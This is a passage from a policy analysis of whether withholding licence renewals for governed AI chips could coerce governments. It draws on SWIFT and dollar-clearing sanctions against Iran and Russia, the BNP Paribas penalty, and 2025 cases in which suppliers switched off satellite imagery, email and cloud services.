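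The target also has to be able to meet the demand in time. Expiry dates supply the deadline that compellence needs, but a government cannot dismantle a large research programme before a three-day licence runs out, so the approver would have to grant short extensions while the work went on. With the evenly spread dates in the example, the share of licences that had expired would rise by about one percentage point a day. That would give the government time to debate and comply, but also to look for help.

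#### A credible threat

A threat to withhold renewals works only if the target believes that the approver is able and willing to carry it out. The approver could prove its ability by letting a small batch of chips expire. Willingness is harder to prove, because it depends on how much the approver would lose. The target might suspect a bluff if withholding renewals would also disable the approver's own chips, bankrupt its exporters or shut down hospitals in a friendly country.

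#### Assurance that compliance ends the pressure

A target that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to give in. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that successful coercion needs both a believable threat and a believable promise not to punish a target that complies. In their account, the credibility of that promise depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint.

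Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the resulting problem the assurance dilemma. The steps a coercer takes to make its threat more believable also make its promise of restraint harder to believe. He thinks this helps explain why powerful states so often fail at coercion. By the counts he cites, American threats have succeeded only 18% to 31% of the time.

Control over renewals would make the dilemma especially sharp. After the target gives in, the approver still has the key, and the next expiry date is at most three months away. Pauly gives three reasons why targets fear punishment even if they comply, and each could apply to chips:

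- A coercer may have several demands. A country that changed its AI policy to get its chips renewed could face the same threat over trade.
- There may be several coercers. If two approvers must both sign, satisfying one does not secure the signature of the other.
- A concession can reveal information that invites further threats. A government that agreed to report all its chips might disclose a data centre that the approver had not known about.

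Pauly suggests that a coercer can reduce these fears by separating its demands, controlling potential spoilers and telling the target what the coercer already knows. Attestation could help with the last, because an approver that already had a full list of the country's chips could show it to the target government.

An approver can also use licences to make an unusually firm promise. Because a chip's owner can block any "off" signal, the approver cannot reliably revoke a licence it has issued. If it answered a concession with a two-year licence, and nothing else on the chip expired sooner, the target would be safe for two years even if the approver changed its mind. The approver would lose its leverage for that time, so it would probably prefer to offer something shorter and less reassuring.

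### Limits on the leverage

The coercing state's own companies would bear some of the damage. Epoch AI estimates that chips NVIDIA made for the Chinese market accounted for about 15% of its AI chip sales while their export was legal. A refusal to renew could lose such sales, as an export ban does, and would also disable chips that customers had already paid for. Those customers might demand refunds. Some of the disabled chips might belong to cloud companies from the coercing state, or run services that those companies sell.

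Using this leverage once might also weaken it. A refusal would show every other buyer that they could not rely on the approver's signature, and a target that got its chips back would have good reason to move its most important work elsewhere before the next dispute. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own innovation. Refused renewals could have the same effect, perhaps more strongly because they hurt sooner. The leverage would probably survive its first use, however, because a country that needed five years to replace its chips would remain exposed for most of that time, and the approver could threaten it again.

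Stockpiling chips would protect a country less against refused renewals than against an export ban. A country that feared a ban could store spare chips and install them as others wore out, but spares that needed the same renewals would be useless if the approver refused to sign. The country would need chips without the mechanism, which would be plentiful for some years. Aarne and Petrie note that almost all of the world's computing power would be free of restrictions when the first chips with the mechanism arrived.

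That would change slowly. If the country in the example began with 100,000 ordinary chips and bought only governed ones as replacements, governed chips would make up a quarter of its stock after one year and half after two. Refusing renewals at the end of the first year would deprive the country of at most 25% of its chips. New firmware could bring some existing chips under licence within a year, according to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), but a government that expected coercion would tell owners not to install it.

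Old chips also remain useful. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's V100, which the paper dates to 2018, sold second-hand for $60 by March 2026, and shows that carefully written software can link many such chips to run a language model with 70 billion parameters. Old chips are far less suited to training the most advanced models. Cutting off governed chips would therefore hurt a country's leading laboratories and largest AI services most, while smaller users could get by on older equipment. *The Closing Window* urges governments to locate existing stockpiles because they cannot restrain AI development on hardware they have lost track of.

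Finally, a state might find a way to keep its chips running without permission. Ansari argues that even a government could not realistically break into thousands of chips one at a time, and that the more serious danger is a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture, which could affect a whole production run. An approver could not rule out such a workaround, and might discover it only when the target's chips kept working after their licences expired.

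## What SWIFT disconnections and dollar-clearing sanctions achieved

No government has yet coerced another by refusing to renew licences for AI chips, so evidence about how this might work has to come from other networks, such as finance, where there is a long record. Since 2012, SWIFT has cut off banks in Iran, North Korea, Russia and Belarus, and the United States has used its control over dollar payments against banks from both friendly and hostile countries. Different organizations run SWIFT's messaging network and the dollar payment system, under different laws, though the two are easy to confuse.

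### Messages and money

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but does not hold money. When a customer in Turkey pays a supplier in Japan, the customer's bank uses SWIFT to tell another bank which account to debit and whom to pay. The network carried more than 9.5 billion messages in 2020, according to *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023).

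SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative owned by about 2,400 financial institutions. It maintains that it has no authority to decide on sanctions and must follow EU regulations, whatever other governments want. It has sometimes refused requests on these grounds. In 2004 human rights groups asked it to remove banks belonging to Myanmar's military rulers, and it declined because no EU law required it to. But in 2017 Belgium made it drop some North Korean banks that were under UN sanctions, and a week later it removed North Korea's remaining banks, though no law required this. It said that those banks no longer met its operating criteria, without explaining what they had done.

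The money itself moves through correspondent banks. Few central banks give accounts to banks with no presence in their country, so a foreign bank that wants to pay in dollars usually keeps an account at a large American bank, its correspondent. The Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a fertilizer producer in Belarus that sells to a customer in Azerbaijan and asks to be paid in dollars. JPMorgan Chase, the correspondent of the customer's bank, debits that bank's account. It then pays Citibank, the correspondent of the producer's bank, through the accounts that both American banks hold at the US Federal Reserve, and Citibank credits the producer's bank. The payment passes through two American banks and the American central bank even though neither the buyer nor the seller is American.

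The institute's example comes from its summary of *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026), which maps correspondent relationships between banks around the world. Of the banks in emerging and developing economies that list any correspondents, 90% have one for dollars. The paper also measures each bank's centrality, based on how often someone who followed links at random would arrive at it. The ten banks with the highest centrality account for 77% of the total in the dollar network, compared with 51% in the euro network.

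American banks must refuse payments for anyone on the Treasury's blacklist, and a foreign bank that disguises such a payment to get it through commits a crime under US law. Secondary sanctions also penalize foreign firms for dealings that don't involve the United States, often by cutting off their access to American banks.

Losing correspondents probably does more damage to a bank than losing SWIFT. A bank without SWIFT can send its instructions some other way, but it still needs a correspondent willing to act on them.

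### American access to SWIFT's records

The United States used SWIFT for surveillance a decade before anyone used it to exclude banks. After September 2001, the Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT itself rather than making demands of any foreign government. At first SWIFT handed over every message sent within a given period, but later subpoenas covered only particular dates and countries. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006, and European authorities objected that it exposed the personal data of non-Americans. In 2007 the United States agreed to use the records only against terrorism, to delete them after five years and to let EU officials monitor the programme.

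SWIFT also reorganized its data centres, and at the end of 2009 stopped storing some of the records on American servers. This could have ended American access to them, since the subpoenas relied on records held in the United States, but the EU negotiated an agreement to keep supplying them. The agreement took effect in August 2010, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* (2019). The Treasury credits the programme with thousands of leads, a figure outsiders cannot check. Moving the records gave the EU a say in how the United States used them, but European governments also wanted the leads and did not try to stop the searches.

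### Iran's banks lose SWIFT twice

The campaign to remove Iranian banks from SWIFT began in January 2012, when the pressure group United Against Nuclear Iran, whose leaders included prominent American diplomats, wrote to SWIFT accusing it of helping Iran to finance a nuclear weapons programme. A US Senate committee then adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself, as Farrell and Newman recount. On March 15, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) prohibited anyone from supplying financial messaging services to listed Iranian banks. SWIFT cut off about 30 of them two days later, and its chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented", according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012).

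The United States and its partners used sanctions to press Iran to limit its nuclear programme. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that sanctions cut Iran's crude oil exports from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million by mid-2013. The economy shrank by 9% in the two years to March 2014, and Iran could not reach more than $120 billion of its reserves in foreign banks. It is hard to say how much of this damage came from losing access to SWIFT, because in the same period the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank.

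Iran did make the concession three years later, in the 2015 nuclear accord, when it accepted limits on its programme and additional inspections in return for relief from many sanctions. In January 2016 the EU took many of the banks off its list and SWIFT reconnected them. Oil exports returned almost to their earlier level, and the economy grew by about 7% that year. Officials in the Obama administration called the accord proof that sanctions work. Other things had changed too, including Iran's president, who had won the 2013 election with a promise to end the country's isolation.

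In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the accord and demanded one that covered more than the nuclear programme. The UK, France, Germany and the EU objected in a joint statement, *Iran Nuclear Deal*, that international inspectors had confirmed Iran's compliance in 12 consecutive reports. This time no EU regulation required SWIFT to act. The EU had even tried to stop SWIFT from complying, using a blocking statute that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions.

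Steven Mnuchin, the US Treasury secretary, said on November 2, 2018 that SWIFT must disconnect Iranian institutions "as soon as technologically feasible to avoid sanctions exposure" (quoted in bne IntelliNews' *SWIFT suspends Iranian banks’ use of interbank transfer network*). Three days later, Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reported that SWIFT was suspending some of the banks. SWIFT called the step regrettable and said it had acted to protect the stability of the financial system.

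The second round of sanctions hurt Iran more than the first. *Iran Under Sanctions* estimates that real income per person fell by about 14% over 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate of decline between 2012 and 2015. But Iran refused to negotiate a revised accord. It also stopped meeting some of its nuclear commitments and apparently attacked commercial ships in the Persian Gulf, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2019).

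The dispute outlasted the sanctions policies of two more administrations and became a war. The United States and Iran have been in military conflict since February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions on Iran* (2026). In June they signed a memorandum to end the fighting and negotiate a final deal, but the memorandum collapsed in July. The United States announced another sanctions campaign in August.

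The United States and its partners used the same network against Iran in both rounds, but the second round did more harm and achieved less. The comparison is far from controlled, since the first round had much wider support and a narrower aim. Still, Pauly's assurance dilemma fits the difference well. By 2018 Iran had already made the concession that the earlier sanctions were meant to secure and had lost the reward anyway, so it had little reason to expect lasting relief from a second concession.

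### The BNP Paribas penalty

Control over dollar clearing has worked more reliably on banks than on governments. Between 2004 and 2012, the French bank BNP Paribas moved more than $8.8 billion through the United States for clients under American sanctions in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. Its staff routed Sudanese payments through "satellite banks" to hide who was behind them. After American banks blocked some Cuban payments in 2006, BNP removed the references to Cuba and resent the money as a lump sum.

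In June 2014, BNP accepted the terms set by federal prosecutors and regulators in Washington and New York. It had to plead guilty, pay $8.97 billion, part with 13 employees, including its chief operating officer, and suspend dollar clearing for a year in the business lines most involved. In 2015 a federal judge added five years of probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate the International Emergency Economic Powers*.

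A complete loss of dollar clearing might have ruined BNP Paribas and hurt its clients around the world. Regulators avoided this by suspending clearing for only part of the bank's business, and they delayed the suspension by six months so that clients could make other arrangements, according to Smith (2014), in *BNP Paribas agrees to pay nearly $9 billion to settle sanctions violations*. BNP took an exceptional charge of €5.8 billion, but the rating agency Fitch expected no lasting damage, according to Banker & Tradesman's *U.S. Imposes Record Fine on BNP in Sanctions Warning to Banks*.

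The penalty mattered more for its effect on other banks. The Manhattan district attorney, whose office had brought seven such cases since 2009, said the cases had changed how all banks do business. He had an interest in making that claim, but events in Iran support it. When the United States reimposed its sanctions in 2018, major companies left Iran rather than risk American penalties, although European governments had urged them to keep trading there.

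### Russian banks and reserves from 2022

Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan agreed to remove some Russian banks from SWIFT, and the EU passed a regulation requiring SWIFT to do so. SWIFT disconnected seven Russian and three Belarusian banks on March 12, and four more in June. The EU at first spared Sberbank and Gazprombank because European buyers used them to pay for Russian energy. The EU cut off more banks in March and July 2025 and banned EU companies from doing any business with some of the banks already disconnected.

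The same governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which Russia still owned but could not spend. A country's foreign reserves are largely deposits at foreign banks and bonds in foreign depositories, and about two thirds of the frozen sum was at Euroclear, a depository in Brussels.

Matvos and Neiman measured what sanctions did to banks between 2021 and 2025, when most of the newly sanctioned banks were Russian. Among banks that reported at least one correspondent, the share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87% before sanctions to 28% afterwards. The share fell from 85% to 22% for the euro and from 53% to 9% for the pound. Some banks kept access to dollars through chains of banks in other countries, but these chains typically took about a third more steps to reach banks in their main trading partners. Each step adds fees, delay and the risk that a bank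 in the chain fails before passing the money on.

Unsanctioned banks in Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar also lost connections in dollars, euros and pounds, although they might have been expected to take over the business of their sanctioned competitors. Matvos and Neiman think foreign banks withdrew because they feared secondary sanctions, later additions to the blacklist or the expense of checking every payment.

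The threat of sanctions did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Western governments then demanded that Russia end the invasion and withdraw, and it did neither. Russia's economy shrank by a little over 1% in 2022 and grew by about 4% in 2023, helped by military spending and continued energy sales. In 2026 the US Congress passed another law on sanctions against Russia.

The measures may still have weakened Russia's war effort by making imports slower and more expensive. In Schelling's terms, this effect would be closer to brute force than to coercion, because it doesn't depend on any decision by the Russian government. It is also much harder to measure than a concession, because nobody knows what Russia would have bought without the measures.

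### How often sanctions succeed

Researchers have tried to estimate how often sanctions succeed from large collections of cases, but they disagree sharply about what to count. The best-known estimate comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They gave each case two scores from one to four, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted nine or more as a success. The 1990 edition found 40 successes in 115 cases since 1914, or about a third.

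Robert Pape re-examined those 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the sanctioning country's demands and no other explanation, such as military force, was more credible. Five cases met both conditions, which would put the success rate across all the sanctions cases in the dataset below 5%.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases |
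|---|---|
| Force, or the threat of it, decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target did not concede what was demanded | 8 |
| The case was not an instance of economic sanctions | 6 |
| The evidence does not settle the outcome | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape was asking sanctions to succeed by themselves, when governments nearly always combine them with diplomacy or military pressure. Pape's standard is more useful to a government that wants to know whether sanctions can replace force, while the standard in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* suits one deciding whether to add sanctions to the pressure it already applies. Applying the latter standard, however, requires a judgment about how much the sanctions contributed.

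The sanctions on South Africa in the 1980s aimed to end apartheid, and apartheid ended, but scholars still dispute how much the sanctions mattered. Cipriani and colleagues cite an estimate that the sanctions cost the country less than 0.25% of its national product a year.

Later datasets have not settled the argument. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* covered about 200 episodes and again found success in roughly a third. The rate was about half when the demand was modest and about 30% when the aim was to change the target's government. The Threat and Imposition of Sanctions dataset, which Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi described in 2014, contains 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that governments never carried out. Leaving out threats can make sanctions look weaker than they are, because targets that expect to give in have good reason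 to do so before sanctions start, which leaves an unusually large share of stubborn targets among the cases where sanctions are imposed.

These rates are weak evidence about control over a hub. Cipriani and colleagues, using a different dataset, the Global Sanctions Database, find that 73% of sanctions episodes in the 1950s involved only trade and other non-financial measures, compared with 41% in the 2010s. Even the financial measures were mostly asset freezes or bans on lending. Governments have used SWIFT against only a handful of countries, too few to estimate a success rate. Among the cases here, the one major concession by a government came in 2015.

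### Attempts to leave

The 2018 cut-off led France, Germany and the United Kingdom to create INSTEX, a clearing house that would let European companies trade with Iran. European importers of Iranian goods would pay European exporters, and Iranian importers would pay Iranian exporters, so money would have to cross the border only when imports and exports didn't balance. Before INSTEX opened, the EU described the plan as "symbolically" ready, according to DW's *SWIFT slows Trump's Iran sanctions* (2018).

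INSTEX, the European clearing house for trade with Iran, completed its first transaction, for medical equipment, in March 2020. It handled no others before its owners closed it in 2023. It gave companies a way to pay, but most stayed out of Iran because they feared American penalties, which INSTEX didn't protect them from. It also needed Iranian exports to Europe to offset European sales to Iran, and Europe had stopped buying Iran's oil.

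Russia started earlier and achieved more. In 2014, after Western politicians called for its removal from SWIFT, it began building its own messaging system, SPFS. More than 400 banks had joined by 2022, most of them from Russia and other former Soviet republics. In 2021 SPFS handled about 20% of transfers within Russia. The system gave Russia a way to keep domestic payments running if SWIFT cut off its banks, which may have been its main purpose. It has been less useful abroad, because a foreign bank that joins gains access mainly to Russian banks and risks Western sanctions. In 2024 the EU also banned European banks outside Russia from connecting to it.

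China's system, CIPS, is the more serious competitor because it also moves money. It opened in 2015 to promote the use of the yuan and grew from 195 participants to 1,280 by January 2022. It processed about 80 trillion yuan ($12.7 trillion) in 2021 and about 175 trillion yuan in 2024. But Cipriani and colleagues put its payment volume at about 0.3% of SWIFT's, and most CIPS transactions still relied on SWIFT messages when they wrote, so CIPS offered limited protection against losing access to SWIFT.

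Countries under heavy sanctions have moved away from the dollar. In 2021, the shortest payment routes from Belarusian banks to more than 80% of foreign institutions used the dollar or the euro, and almost none used the yuan. By 2025, less than half of the shortest routes used the dollar or the euro, and about 20% used the yuan, more than used the dollar alone.

Moving to another Western currency did not protect Russia. *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit* (Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry, 2025) examines bank lending to Russia after the American and European sanctions of 2014, which did not restrict any particular currency. The dollar's share of foreign banks' claims on Russia fell from 65% to 25% by 2021, while the euro's rose from 20% to 45%. In 2022 the EU joined the United States in cutting off Russian banks.

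Outside the heavily sanctioned countries, use of the dollar has barely declined. In the other countries that Matvos and Neiman studied, the share of shortest routes that ran through the yuan rose by only about one percentage point between 2021 and 2025, and the dollar's and euro's shares hardly changed. The dollar's share of SWIFT payments by value rose from 39% at the end of 2020 to close to half in 2025, while the yuan's was around 3%. The SWIFT figures leave out payments that avoid SWIFT, so they probably understate the yuan's share.

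The dollar's share of central banks' reserves began a slow decline long before the sanctions on Russia. According to the International Monetary Fund, in 1999 the dollar made up about 71% of reserves whose currency is known, compared with 59% at the end of 2021 and 57% in 2025. Much of the difference went into currencies such as the Canadian and Australian dollars, issued by countries that joined the sanctions. Central banks also bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice the average of the previous decade. This is a stronger sign of worry, because a government that keeps gold in its own vaults doesn't have to rely on a foreign depository.

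So far, the countries that have left SWIFT and the dollar are mostly those that sanctions pushed out. Countries that merely feared exclusion have built backup systems but kept using both. Some observers expected a much larger shift. IESE Insight, a business school's publication, predicted in 2022 that the exclusion of Russian banks would be "the end of SWIFT as we know it", arguing that a single exception gives others a reason to build alternatives. A 2025 essay in Project Syndicate warned that such tactics would eventually split global trade into rival blocs. Both predictions may prove right in the long run, and the growth of CIPS and the purchases of gold are consistent with them.

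### What carries over to chips

The 2018 case shows that neutrality may not protect a keyholder from coercion. SWIFT was a cooperative based in Europe with a policy of neutrality, and a European law was supposed to shield it from American orders, but it still gave in to an American threat. An international body in Geneva that signed chip updates would be open to the same pressure if its staff, banks or suppliers depended on the United States. Dividing the signing keys among rival states, as Aarne and Petrie propose, would offer better protection, because a threat that worked on one keyholder wouldn't produce the other signatures.

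Chip vendors might also withdraw from unsanctioned customers, as foreign banks did. A vendor that faced large penalties for licensing the wrong customer might refuse a whole country to be safe. A narrow measure could then affect hospitals and universities that the governments behind it had meant to leave alone.

Sanctioned banks can often still make payments through intermediaries. If Citibank closes a Belarusian bank's account, a bank in a third country may pass on its payments for a fee. But if a chip needs a particular signature, its owner can't buy a substitute from someone else at any price. The owner's closest alternative would be to rent computing power abroad, and the supplier would risk losing its own licences. Refusing to renew a chip's licence could therefore be a more complete cutoff than any financial sanction has been.

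Withholding chip updates could take away the use of something a country already has. In that respect, the freeze on Russia's reserves is a closer precedent than the loss of SWIFT, which makes new payments difficult. Central banks can respond to the risk of a freeze by bringing assets home, as they do with gold, but a governed chip moved to a domestic data centre would still need the foreign signature.

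The biggest difference between payment networks and governed chips is how hard they would be to leave. A payment network becomes more useful with each member, so a bank that left SWIFT for a smaller system would lose direct contact with most other banks. A data centre that replaced its governed chips with equally good ungoverned ones would lose nothing, no matter how many other countries kept theirs. Shared programming tools create some pull towards the most popular chips, but data centres can exchange data without using the same chips.

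Buyers could therefore abandon governed chips one at a time. They have not been able to do this with the dollar, so its resilience since 2022 is weak evidence that governed chips would keep their customers after a similar shock. The difficulty of making a competitive chip would keep buyers from leaving. Russia built a working messaging system within a few years because SWIFT's message formats are public and the technology is ordinary. Advanced chips are much harder to copy, so a country that lost its renewals might be helpless for longer than a bank that lost SWIFT. But once a rival manufacturer offered a comparable chip that didn't need the foreign signature, the approver's leverage over new buyers could disappear much faster than American leverage over payments has.

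## When foreign suppliers withheld or switched off technology

A supplier that disables software or equipment takes away something the user already relies on and has usually paid for. Withholding a chip's renewal would be more like this than like payment sanctions, which stop a bank from making new transfers. At least four users lost technology in roughly this way in 2025. The table runs from the case in which a government acted most directly to the one in which the supplier acted on its own terms.

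| User | What it lost | Ground for the cut-off | Time from trigger to cut-off | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Satellite images bought by the US government | Directive from the US administration | About a day | Access returned within a week |
| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court | Microsoft email | US sanctions on him | About three months at most | He moved to a Swiss provider |
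| Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner | Email, work software and its own data | EU sanctions, as Microsoft read them | Ten days at most | Microsoft restored service two days after a court stepped in |
| A unit of Israel's defence ministry | Some cloud storage and AI services | Microsoft's terms of service | Seven weeks | Microsoft kept its cybersecurity work for Israel going |

All four users lost services that ran on someone else's computers, so the supplier could stop the services without touching anything the user owned. But a supplier cannot stop a chip in a foreign data centre from working unless the chip depends on something the supplier provides.

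Reports of physical machines being locked remotely are rarer. In 2022 CNN reported, citing an unnamed businessman, that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealership in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine. Some of it reached Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't start it because someone had locked it remotely. They were reportedly looking for consultants who could get around the lock. If the account is right, a remote lock can work on heavy equipment more than a thousand kilometres away, but the rightful owner wanted this lock used, so the case is weak evidence about coercing a customer.

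### A government closes its own portal

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs a portal for satellite images that the government has bought from companies such as Maxar. Ukraine had accounts on the portal and used the images to target Russian strategic sites and positions near the front, according to a Ukrainian government page, *Maxar restores Ukrainian users' access to GEGD satellite images* (2025).

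Arab News reported that the CIA director said on March 5, 2025, that Washington had suspended intelligence-sharing with Ukraine. Ukrainian forces lost access to satellite images the next day, according to Seyler (2025) of ABC News. Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025) recounts that users received notices that their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request". The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) confirmed that it was following the administration's directive.

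The US government had stopped sharing satellite images it had bought, but it had not stopped companies from selling their own. Maxar said that its other customer programmes had not changed, and industry sources in Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) said that their companies could still photograph Ukraine. The government needed no sanctions law to stop sharing the images, and Ukraine, as a guest user of an American government system, had no obvious court to appeal to.

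Ukraine regained access to the images on March 12, a day after talks that also ended a halt in American military aid, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025). At those talks, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Of the four cases, this one looks most like successful coercion. The United States wanted Ukraine to negotiate, the harm began almost at once, and relief quickly followed the concession. But the United States had also stopped sending weapons and other intelligence, so nobody can say how much losing the images contributed.

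### A sanctions order reaches an email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, prosecutes war crimes. The United States is not a member and objects to the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. On February 6, 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, by executive order. Quell (2026) reports in *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC* that Khan lost access to his Microsoft email and bank accounts. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, according to JusticeInfo.

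Who switched off the account is still disputed. In a statement on May 28, Microsoft (2025) said that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also denied that the company had stopped serving the court, according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Both denials are about service to the court as a whole, so they could be true even if Microsoft itself disconnected Khan.

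In February 2026, British members of parliament on the Business and Trade Committee pressed Microsoft further (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told them that the decision had been the ICC's. One member replied that Khan had no reason to stop using his own account and that Microsoft must have cut him off. "We did," Milward answered, then added that the ICC could switch its own users on and off. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft later apologized to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, but maintained that the court decided who had access.

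Khan lost his email account either way. The order didn't have to mention email to have this effect, because it barred Americans from providing services to the people it listed. The US Treasury office that administers sanctions, OFAC, issued detailed rules later. Its *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025) took effect only on July 1 and left further guidance and exemptions for later. Until then, Microsoft and the court had to judge for themselves how far the order went, and Microsoft risked penalties if it read the order too narrowly.

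The court took Khan's experience as a warning and during 2026 replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, a German product, and arranged fallbacks for banking and health insurance, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). It also paid its staff months in advance. The EU could do little more to help. Its blocking statute had failed to protect SWIFT in 2018, and Quell notes that it might not cover the ICC at all, because the court is an international body, not a European one.

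On October 9, 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court (ICC). It gave American companies six months to end their business there (Lee, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, 2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." But the same day, the Treasury issued a licence for certain dealings in telecommunications and enterprise software, according to the sanctions compliance blog Mr. Sanctions (*October 9, 2026*, 2026). Later that month, Drimble's *Internationaal Strafhof krijgt uitzondering op Amerikaanse sancties en mag techdiensten blijven gebruiken* (2026) reported that the court is allowed to keep using American technology, including Google's and Microsoft's.

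The United States has not shut off the court's technology, but it has shown that it could. The exemption works rather like an operating licence for a chip, except that the Treasury can withdraw it at any time, whereas a signed licence would keep the chip running until it expired. The court had about twenty months between the sanctions on Khan and those on the court itself, which was enough time to replace its office software but would not have been enough to develop a competitive AI chip.

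### A refinery loses its software

Nayara Energy owns about 8% of India's refining capacity, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. The EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, as part of a package against Russia. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within ten days. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and to Microsoft's products, despite holding "fully paid-up licences", according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

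No Indian or American law required Microsoft to suspend Nayara's services. Nayara argued in court that EU sanctions did not bind Microsoft in either country, according to Dhanam Online's *Delhi HC notice to Microsoft over suspension of services*. S&P Global reports that Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. But EU law does bind Microsoft's large European subsidiaries, so its lawyers had some reason for caution. Microsoft did not publicly explain its decision at the time.

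Nayara, like Khan, found another email provider, the Indian company Rediff, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. It also took Microsoft to court at home, which Khan did not, petitioning the Delhi High Court for breach of contract under India's arbitration law (WorldECR, 2025). The court issued a notice to Microsoft on Monday, July 28, and Microsoft restored the services on Wednesday morning, before the hearing.

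According to Rediff (2025), the court recorded that the immediate complaint was settled and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. Nayara called the outcome a decision in its favour. The court did not have to decide whether a foreign vendor may enforce EU sanctions in India, so the next Indian company in this position will have a precedent for getting a quick hearing, but not for how that legal question should be decided.

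The lost software probably did less damage than the sanctions themselves. Nayara had to reduce refinery output because it lacked fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). A refinery can run for some days with improvised email, but an AI laboratory could not improvise a substitute for its chips. The laboratory also could not count on a court order, because an Indian judge can pressure a vendor with offices and customers in India but cannot make a keyholder in another country sign a file.

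### A vendor enforces its own terms

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian alleged that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. It found evidence for parts of the report, including that Israel's defense ministry used storage in the Netherlands, and on September 25 it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services (Microsoft, 2025). In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith told employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to offer its customers.

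The legal basis was Microsoft's contract with the ministry. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* explains that the ministry was an ordinary commercial customer, bound by terms that prohibit uses which facilitate mass surveillance of civilians. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records and did not open the ministry's files. The records were enough to show how much the ministry was storing and which AI services it used. Licence requests could similarly reveal how heavily an owner uses its chips.

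The seven weeks between the article and the cut-off also gave the unit time to act. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. With some warning, a customer can copy its files to a competing provider. A chip owner can move its programs to other hardware, but it can't copy the chips themselves.

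### Shut-offs that people feared

British politicians fear that Washington could cut off Britain's cloud services, though it has never done so. At the hearing in February 2026, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, noted that the White House preferred to use tariffs and asked what would stop it from suspending cloud services in the future. Another member, Charlie Maynard, argued that Microsoft would eventually obey Washington, which had more leverage over the company than anyone else did.

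Milward replied that the United States had little reason to cut off an ally that buys so much of its technology. He also offered some practical protection. Microsoft sells a version of its cloud that can run disconnected "over a period of time" for some work, and it has promised to defend government customers in American courts. The disconnected version would help for as long as it could run without contacting Microsoft, so a buyer would need to know whether that meant days or years.

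In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML is the only maker of these machines, which print the smallest features on leading chips. Nobody is known to have used this ability, and the Taiwanese customer might welcome it, since its purpose would be to keep the machines from an occupier. But the switch would also work against the customer, which would have to trust ASML and the Dutch government never to use it that way.

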